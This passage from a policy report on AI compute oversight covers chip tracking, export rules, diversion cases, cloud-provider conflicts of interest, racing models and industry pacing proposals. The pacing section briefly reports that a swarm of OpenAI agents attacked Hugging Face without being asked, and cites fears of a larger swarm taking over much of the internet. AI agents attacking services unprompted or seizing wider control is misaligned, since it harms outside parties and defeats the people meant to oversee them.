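Location checks do not replace inspections. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, but usually has to damage the chip in a way an inspector would notice. Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' sites after delivery.

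### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could verify whether the chips had been diverted to a country of concern. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

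The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

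Accounts from the industry conflict on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least a basic location check is workable.

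The bill allows several ways to track chips, including site inspections, statements by companies and location signals, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Its choice would determine how much the number of owners matters. Location signals would cost little more with 200 foreign owners than with five, but the cost of inspections would rise with each additional site.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. This matters for sampling because the calculation of 299 checks assumes that owners can't tell which chips an inspector will ask for or when. With enough warning, an owner could prepare for the visit. Rehman also objects to the committee's deadline, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

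### A security rule built on approved operators

The US government had already tried to control where chips went by relying on large, approved owners. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere but created several exceptions to that requirement. It counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed on which an H100 scores about 15,800.

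| Route | Who could use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal validated user | approved companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied or partner countries | at least 75% of chips in those countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country |
| National validated user | approved companies from anywhere except arms-embargoed countries | a separate approval and a maximum size for each country |
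| Small-order exemption | buyers outside arms-embargoed countries | 26.9 million TPP a year for each parent company, or about 1,700 H100s |
| Ordinary licence | other buyers | 790 million TPP for each country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |

American universal users also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Companies in the 18 partner countries could receive chips for use there without a licence, and a country could double its chip limit by giving the US government security assurances.

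A universal user needed only one approval to build data centres in most of the world, although it had to tell BIS about each new location 180 days before sending chips there. The limits suited companies that already had data centres in many countries. A cloud provider with a single site in the Gulf could not have kept 75% of its chips in the United States and its partner countries, and as a national user it would have needed another approval for every country it expanded into. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, each needed its own approval, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Approval was therefore simplest for companies that owned and ran their own data centres, as hyperscalers mostly do.

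The small-order exemption covered buyers too small to be worth approving. At 40% of peak speed, 1,700 H100s perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, which is below the EU's reporting threshold for models. The limit applied to the parent company, so a firm could not raise it by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer within 30 days of the export, and the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit.

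Small orders, however, did not count towards a country's limit. A hundred unrelated buyers in one country could have imported 170,000 H100s a year, more than three times what the country could receive under ordinary licences in three years. BIS would have had a certificate for each buyer but would not have approved any of them beforehand. Under this rule, BIS would therefore have had less control over chips spread across many small buyers than over the same chips bought by one company.

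Nobody knows whether approved operators would have lost fewer chips than others. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it noted that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

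### The export rules now in force

The November 2026 rule on remote access also changed how the United States controls shipments. It abolished the small-order exemption, both kinds of validated user for data centres, and the division of countries into tiers (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In their place, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

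Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports. According to National Law Review, each report must list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. The reports come close to a sales registry for those five countries, but they record shipments, not individual chips. The exemption depends on nationality, not size, so CoreWeave and Amazon both qualify, while a Malaysian cloud of any size needs a licence.

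According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that needs no licence must still tell the buyer that a later change of use may require one. When there are many buyers, the government depends on many firms to notice and report such changes. Malaysia is adding its own check. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

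Sales to China fall under a different rule. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing licences for certain chips by default and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. The most advanced chip allowed is Nvidia's H200, which the company says it has stopped selling there. Another measure attached to the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of the next generation of chips to China for at least 18 months.

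### What kinds of firms appear in diversion cases

The documented cases mostly involve trading companies and little-known intermediaries, some of which bought very large amounts of hardware. No hyperscaler is accused of diverting chips in the cases described here.

The largest alleged diversion appears in charges the US Justice Department filed in March 2026. Prosecutors say that one company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations. At the rough price per chip in the INF Tech deal, $510 million would buy about 12,000 chips, less than half the number of H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, though newer chips are faster.

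Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has bought $4.6 billion worth of hardware, according to an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating the company for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted all of its chips there. Purchases on this scale are not evidence of diversion, but the dispute shows how long it can take to establish the facts about a single firm, and vetting two hundred such firms would be much harder.

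C4ADS also found smaller dealers, tracing $13.4 million worth of restricted chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, about a fortieth of the amount in the American charges. The office of Senator Mike Rounds says that reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

These cases are a poor sample because they include only what investigators found, and large deals leave more traces. Still, they suggest that a regulator should pay most attention to new companies that suddenly place very large orders. Such companies can appear even when hyperscalers own most of the world's chips, as the ones in these cases did. The British and European cloud cases would not directly create more such companies, because lower exit fees and fairer software licences do not give an unknown trading firm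 access to chips.

Rounds's own bill, which has passed the Senate, would help detect illegal exports by firms that inspectors rarely visit by rewarding people who report them. An informant whose original information led to a penalty could receive 10% to 30% of the fine.

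## Cloud providers that oversee their own models and investments

A provider's knowledge of its customers helps a regulator only if the provider reports it. The largest compute providers have reasons not to report it, because they train frontier models themselves or own shares in companies that do. A concentrated market can therefore weaken oversight.

Heim and colleagues, who want governments to use providers as intermediaries, concede that when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, both profit from rapid progress in AI and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest, among other things, using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives. Many industries already restrict how a company that runs a platform may do business on it. Competition policy and safety oversight agree most clearly on such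 limits, which a competition authority would want in order to protect rival developers and a safety regulator would want so that it could trust the provider's records.

The conflict of interest affects some of a provider's roles more than others. The provider and the developer both want to protect a model from theft, and a provider that charges by use has a commercial reason to measure use accurately. The conflict is greatest when the provider has to report a customer's violation to a government or cut that customer off.

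### Developers that own their compute

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly train their models on their own or a parent company's chips, so officials have no outside provider's invoices to compare with the companies' reports.

A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations but report 3 × 10^25, which is below the American thresholds. If it rented the chips, the cloud provider's bill would show about ten times as many chip-hours as the report implied. A developer using its own data centre would both write the report and keep the usage logs.

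Counting a site's chips gives only an upper limit on the compute used for training. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, but the owner might have used some of the chips for other products or rented them to customers, as Google does.

Outside inspectors would therefore need a chip count that doesn't depend on the owner's word, access to the logs of which chips were assigned to which jobs, and a way to test those logs. They could compare the logs with the site's power use or, if chip makers adopted Shavit's design, with the fingerprints saved on the chips. Heim and colleagues also recommend spot checks and a whistleblower scheme, since employees may be the only people who know that a log is false.

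Another option is for outside evaluators to work inside the developer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic will accept them. This check doesn't rely on a cloud provider, so it could also work at Google or Meta if the evaluators could see the compute records.

A more competitive cloud market would not solve this problem. Meta has no cloud business, and it would still keep its own logs if AWS were half its current size.

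### Developers whose provider is also an investor

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and some of their main providers own shares in them. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. FTC staff relied mainly on information the companies supplied up to September 2024 and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

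The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity and certain revenue-sharing rights. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

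The cloud companies also gained access to confidential information, including model specifications, development methods and finances. In at least one partnership, the companies placed employees in each other's teams. Another partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly, so the developer could not release a new model on its own first.

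An ordinary cloud provider cannot see what a customer's computation produced, but a provider that has invested in the developer, and has the model's specifications and engineers on the developer's premises, probably can. This investor may therefore be the regulator's best-informed source, but also the least willing to share what it knows.

To use that knowledge, a regulator would need the power to demand the partnership's records without waiting for the provider to report. It would also need to protect employees of both companies who come forward. Records from another cloud provider with no stake in the developer would also help.

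The same access creates a different risk because the cloud companies also compete with the developers. According to the FTC, one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. A law requiring providers to collect more details about training would give them more information about their rivals. A provider might also be too quick to report a competitor. The staff who handle these reports would have to work separately from the provider's AI business.

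### How the partnerships have changed

Since the FTC's study, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI has become less exclusive, while the sums involved in Anthropic's partnerships have grown enormously.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud, though its products still normally launch on Azure first. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030.

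The amendment also removed a clause that would have let OpenAI stop paying Microsoft once it reached artificial general intelligence (Verdict, *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*). The clause made Microsoft a poor judge of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft stood to lose money if others concluded that they were extremely capable. That conflict of interest is gone, but Microsoft still has a large financial interest in OpenAI, from which it received $24.1 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). It also develops its own frontier models and is free to compete with OpenAI directly (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

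In the filing it published in October 2026, Anthropic calls the large clouds "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through their platforms made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023.

Amazon has less formal influence over Anthropic than Microsoft once had over OpenAI. Its stake cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. But Amazon's shares would still lose value if a regulator stopped a training run. Some of the funding also depends on Anthropic's growth. Amazon will lend up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity targets, and Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic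 IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The table compares the public figures in the FTC report with more recent ones. Accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing differ on how much Amazon has invested. The figure for Google's investment comes from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and the figure for Anthropic's spending with Google comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

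| Partnership | In the FTC report, January 2025 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion and was the exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft is a major shareholder, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion | Amazon has invested $13 billion to $18 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion |
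| Google and Anthropic | Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion | Google has committed up to $40 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion |

### What an investor could lose by reporting

A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong the incentive to conceal a violation could be. Let *L* be what the provider loses by reporting it, *p* the chance that the government would discover it anyway, and *F* the penalty for concealing it. A provider that cares only about money reports the violation if

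*pF* > *L*.

Bloomberg calculated that Amazon's economic stake in Anthropic was roughly 9%. Before the listing, reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If a report to the government delayed a model and reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, an investor with a 9% stake would lose

0.09 × 0.01 × $1.5 trillion = $1.35 billion.

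The penalty would have to exceed $13.5 billion if the government had a 10% chance of discovering the concealment, or $2.7 billion if the chance were 50%. The 1% loss and the chances of discovery are illustrative, and executives also worry about their reputations and criminal charges. But the example suggests that ordinary fines would do little to deter concealment unless inspections were likely to discover it.

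The cloud contract may cause less of a conflict than the shares. Anthropic must pay Amazon the $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon would still get this minimum payment if a report stopped Anthropic's training, provided Anthropic could pay. One cloud company wrote in an internal document obtained by the FTC that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. A law that asked providers to cut off customers would still need to specify that doing so on a regulator's orders is not a breach of contract.

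### Customers at arm's length

Oversight is easiest when the provider neither owns shares in the developer nor competes with it. The regulator can then compare the developer's report with the provider's bills, and to deceive the regulator, two companies with different interests would have to falsify their records in the same way. The regulator would still need to inspect some of the provider's records, because the provider wants to keep the developer as a customer.

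This pressure may be stronger on smaller cloud providers. A contract worth $2 billion a year is 2% of sales for a provider with $100 billion in annual revenue, but half for one with $4 billion. A market with many small providers would have fewer conflicts of interest from shareholdings if those providers did not invest in their customers, but some of them might depend heavily on a single developer for revenue.

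Most of the largest providers invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, or compete with them. Amazon and Microsoft both joined OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, according to Verdict. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as significant investors in Anthropic. SpaceXAI rents a data centre to Anthropic and also competes with it. Nvidia also joined OpenAI's funding round, which matters for chip tracking schemes that rely on Nvidia to check its customers.

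So when a developer adds another hyperscaler, the new provider isn't necessarily an independent record keeper. An unconnected neocloud could be more useful to a regulator, even if it hosted only part of the training. It would not know the total computation, but the regulator could use its bills to check whether the developer had left that part out of its report.

### What structural separation would change

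Ramzanali wants to separate clouds from AI businesses and require clouds to verify their customers. The essay describes these and several related policies as useful on their own but more effective together. The combination suits oversight because a cloud with no AI business has less reason to protect one developer or misuse information about another.

However, Ramzanali's proposed rules would leave some of the largest conflicts in place. The rules exempt private clouds, so Google and Meta could still train models on their own chips and keep their own logs. Any separated AI business could do the same if it later built its own data centres.

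The rules might not affect Amazon's investment in Anthropic either. Ramzanali's sample bill treats a 25% holding as control, and Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%, so an independent AWS could own Amazon's present stake in Anthropic and still supply the company. A rule meant for oversight would need a much lower limit for providers that have to report on their customers. With a 1% stake, the loss in the earlier example would fall from $1.35 billion to $150 million.

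Separation could also create new security risks. A company that trains models in its own data centres doesn't have to entrust those models to another firm or share its technical plans with that firm. After a separation it might have to do both, and every handover of sensitive information is another chance for a leak. The companies would also have to agree on who responds to a break-in.

The existing partnerships suggest that such handovers are workable. OpenAI and Anthropic already train on other companies' hardware and help some cloud companies design chips. One company told the FTC that exchanged employees were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Ramzanali's bill would bar separated companies from sharing staff, so they would need more formal channels. Those channels might slow urgent security work, but they would also make it easier to trace who received what.

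### The case for relying on large providers

Despite their conflicts of interest, large providers may be better intermediaries than small ones. They can employ more security and compliance staff, they have more business to lose in a scandal, and they have dealt with regulators for longer.

The argument is most convincing for security, where a new cloud company may struggle to match a large one's spending. Heim and colleagues note that some large providers already hold classified government information, but also cite successful attacks on compute providers. Ramzanali adds that human error caused outages at AWS and Azure in October 2025, and that earlier cloud weaknesses helped Russian hackers get into US government websites. These incidents show that large clouds also fail, but we can't tell from them whether small ones fail more often.

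Good security doesn't make a provider willing to report its customers, and neither does size, as the Bank of Boston's fine showed. A large company has more to lose from a scandal, but it can also pay a fine more easily and may own a more valuable stake in the customer.

The evidence that conflicts of interest lead to false reports is indirect. Heim and colleagues infer the danger from the companies' financial interests and give no example of a false report. FTC staff documented the companies' shared interests and access to information, but they were studying competition, not reports to safety regulators. The US rule that would have made cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs never took effect, so it produced no reports. A regulator could gather better evidence by obtaining a developer's billing records from all its providers and checking whether those that own shares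 in it contradict the developer's reports less often than the others do.

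## The number of frontier developers, racing, and power in few hands

More companies may try to build frontier models if they can get cheap compute, and a company in a close race has a reason to do less safety work. But if only a few companies can get it, they gain power over their customers and perhaps over governments. Both dangers depend on the number of frontier developers, which most cloud remedies affect only indirectly.

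### Why a race could make developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

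A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, neither knows how capable anyone is, and both have chosen the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s*, so this adds about 0.01 × *s* to its expected payoff. However, the half of the time it would have won anyway now carries an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. A team therefore benefits from lowering safety as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both teams end up at 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50%.

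With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the same cut costs just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until *s* = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. For *n* teams, the general result is

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases.

| What each team knows | Enmity *e* | Weight of capability *µ* | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
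|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| nothing | 1 | 3 | 0% | 40% |
| its own capability | 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |

A high *µ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. In the last row, extra teams make the race safer because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that reducing the number of teams helps in most situations.

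With two teams, the risk in the first row rises from 50% to 67% if both know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. This is a reason to keep training-run reports confidential, since publishing them would show developers how close their rivals are.

### A newer model with more detail

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's business. With three labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning the market.

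| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of arriving early so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the differences between the rows are more informative than the figures themselves.

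Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. Making each of three labs spend 25% of its compute on safety, instead of 5%, lowers it by about as much, to 53.6%, even though the labs respond by racing faster. A common rule on speed lowers it by 69 points. Keeping a fourth lab out of the market prevents a rise of only six points. In this model, a government that could impose a common rule would reduce the risk far more by doing so than by limiting the number of labs.

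In the main version, Gan assumes that more labs add danger only if they race harder. Gan also considers a version in which every lab adds its own danger. Labs may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

Openness could also slow the race. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read what they published. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This weakens the case for confidential reports.

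### Objections to the racing models

Drug companies compete hard to be first but rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability and customers who prefer proven medicines, all of which make a company's safety failures hurt the company itself. Customers find it harder to judge the safety of AI. The comparison suggests that the racing models describe an industry with weak rules, and that stronger rules could change the result even if the number of firms stayed the same.

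There is some evidence that people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development in every version of the game, including the one with the highest private risk. But they had no regulator, insurer or safety staff to answer to, as a real developer might.

Averages can also hide the least cautious developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which that developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though most of the programmes were far from the frontier.

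### Would cheaper cloud services bring in new developers?

Cloud terms are a minor obstacle for a company that wants to reach the frontier. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's data, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that much compute for a year at an illustrative $2 an hour would cost $10.8 billion. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) gives 30% as an example of a large cloud company's profit margin. If competition removed that entire margin, the bill would still be about $7.5 billion. Moving ten petabytes of data at an egress fee of $0.05 a gigabyte would cost $500,000.

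Chips can also be scarce at any price. In the AI Now Institute guide *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) describe how Microsoft was reportedly rationing its hardware and how Nvidia favoured smaller clouds such as CoreWeave over large customers that were designing their own chips. They add that developers need rare skills to use scarce hardware well, and that providing access to compute won't by itself undo the market's concentration. Chip production has grown enormously since those 2023 shortages, but so has the amount of compute a frontier developer uses.

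An equal-access duty only moves scarce chips from one developer to another, whereas every new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. But Gan cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts those resources towards speed.

An entrant must also get close to the leader to affect its behaviour. In Armstrong's model, if all teams know one another's capabilities and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team. If the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the lead is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.3 leaves the risk at 60%, but adding one with 0.8, which becomes the runner-up, cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%.

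Lower fees and fairer licences are more likely to produce the weak third team than the strong one. For a training run of 10^25 operations, removing a 30% margin would cut the $14 million bill by about $4 million. That saving could matter to a small developer, whose model might still be dangerous if someone misused it. But the companies able to become a close second can already raise billions and build their own data centres, as SpaceXAI did.

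### The claim that concentration causes haste

Vipra and Myers West argue the opposite, that concentration gives cloud companies an incentive to protect their dominance by "racing to release products before they're ready for widespread use". Data centres are expensive to build and lose money when idle, so a cloud company wants customers to use large models and to get used to its services before a rival's.

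The guide gives no example of a premature release alongside this claim, and it doesn't compare large cloud companies with small ones. A small company that is running out of money may be in an even greater hurry. The argument does show that concentration and racing can occur together. Two rivals are enough for a 50% risk in the simplest model above, and three large cloud companies can compete intensely.

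Only a single developer has no one to race, and with one lab, Gan's formula gives the same slow pace as the common rule. Taken alone, the racing models therefore favour a monopoly, partly because they count disasters and leave out what the winner does with an AI that works. Armstrong's model, for example, counts a perfectly safe AI that obeys one ambitious person as a success.

### Coordination among a few companies

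A small number of developers may find it easier to agree to slow down. The textbook theory of cartels shows why. Suppose *n* firms keep an agreement and share a profit of 1 each year. A firm that breaks it takes the whole profit for one year and gets nothing afterwards. If each firm values next year's profit at a fraction *δ* of this year's, it keeps the agreement when

(1/*n*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, which means *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

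Two firms need a *δ* of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95, so each firm must be more patient when there are more of them. The theory also assumes that the contest repeats. A developer that expects to win a permanent lead by cheating once has no reason to fear what its rivals will do afterward.

A public test of whether the leading companies wanted such an agreement came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which their models become more capable. He argued for this because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of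 the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do, and give them the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step may conflict with antitrust law, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver.

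Miller reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Forty companies would probably not respond so quickly. But endorsing an idea is easy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, which arose in a model OpenAI had not released.

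Gan's model suggests that a voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If only one lab slows down in the model, its rivals also slow down, but by less. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

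The companies would also have to prove they were keeping to a limit. The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts this with arms control. A satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training its next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Compute providers can often tell the two apart, so their records could help verify a limit on training, although the records would not show how much a model had improved.

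By November, Amodei was putting more emphasis on law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that fully improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A law binds companies that would not have joined an agreement, so it depends less on there being few companies.

### Why critics distrust the companies that want to slow down

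The companies that would set the pace also profit from having few competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic and other large developers because new companies could not afford to comply with heavy rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said in August, before the essay appeared, that Anthropic tries to design its proposals to slow frontier companies but not their smaller rivals.

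In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing makes AI riskier but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down, and a limit that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader most.

Anthropic hopes to lead the industry and so persuade others to copy its safety practices, but Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), considers this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence while its own safety standards remain too low.

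### Market power and political influence

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and argue that a firm can use its power in one layer to gain an advantage in another. A cloud company that also sells AI applications can give its own products better terms, earlier access to new models or scarce capacity. It can also copy a customer's product, as several companies have accused AWS of doing. Investors may avoid funding a start-up whose supplier can copy its idea.

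They accept that working in several layers may have technical benefits, but outsiders can't easily tell a technical reason from a commercial excuse. They want an expert regulator to have the power to collect the necessary information.

Their political argument is more relevant to AI oversight. Large companies lobby on taxes, labour and regulation far beyond their own industry, and political scientists have found that companies and wealthy people influence policy more than others do. Most of this research is about business in general, but if it also applies to AI, the firms that a regulator relies on to identify customers and report training runs can weaken the laws that require this, or offer their cooperation in return for rules that suit them. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that waiting to regulate gives AI companies time to entrench this influence.

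Narechania and Sitaraman show how concentration among models can also turn an ordinary error into a national emergency, because users lack alternatives. In their hypothetical example, most hospitals use one model to diagnose patients, and a hidden flaw in that model leads doctors in many places to make the same mistake at once.

### When one provider fails

On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging services and government websites in several countries for much of the day. Amazon traced the fault to a flaw in software that updates the internet addresses of one of its databases.

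A customer can protect itself against outages by keeping working copies of its systems on two clouds. If each cloud is down 0.1% of the time, a customer of one loses almost nine hours a year. If the two fail independently, both are down at once for about half a minute a year. But clouds may share a weakness, and running everything twice is expensive. Lower egress fees and compatible systems make it less expensive, so the remedies now under way in the UK address the danger of outages fairly directly. Splitting AWS into two companies would help less, because customers who relied on the Virginia data centres would still lose service when those data centres failed.

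### When a provider cuts off a customer

Cloud companies already cut off customers who break their contracts. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft examined its own business records, without reading the unit's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

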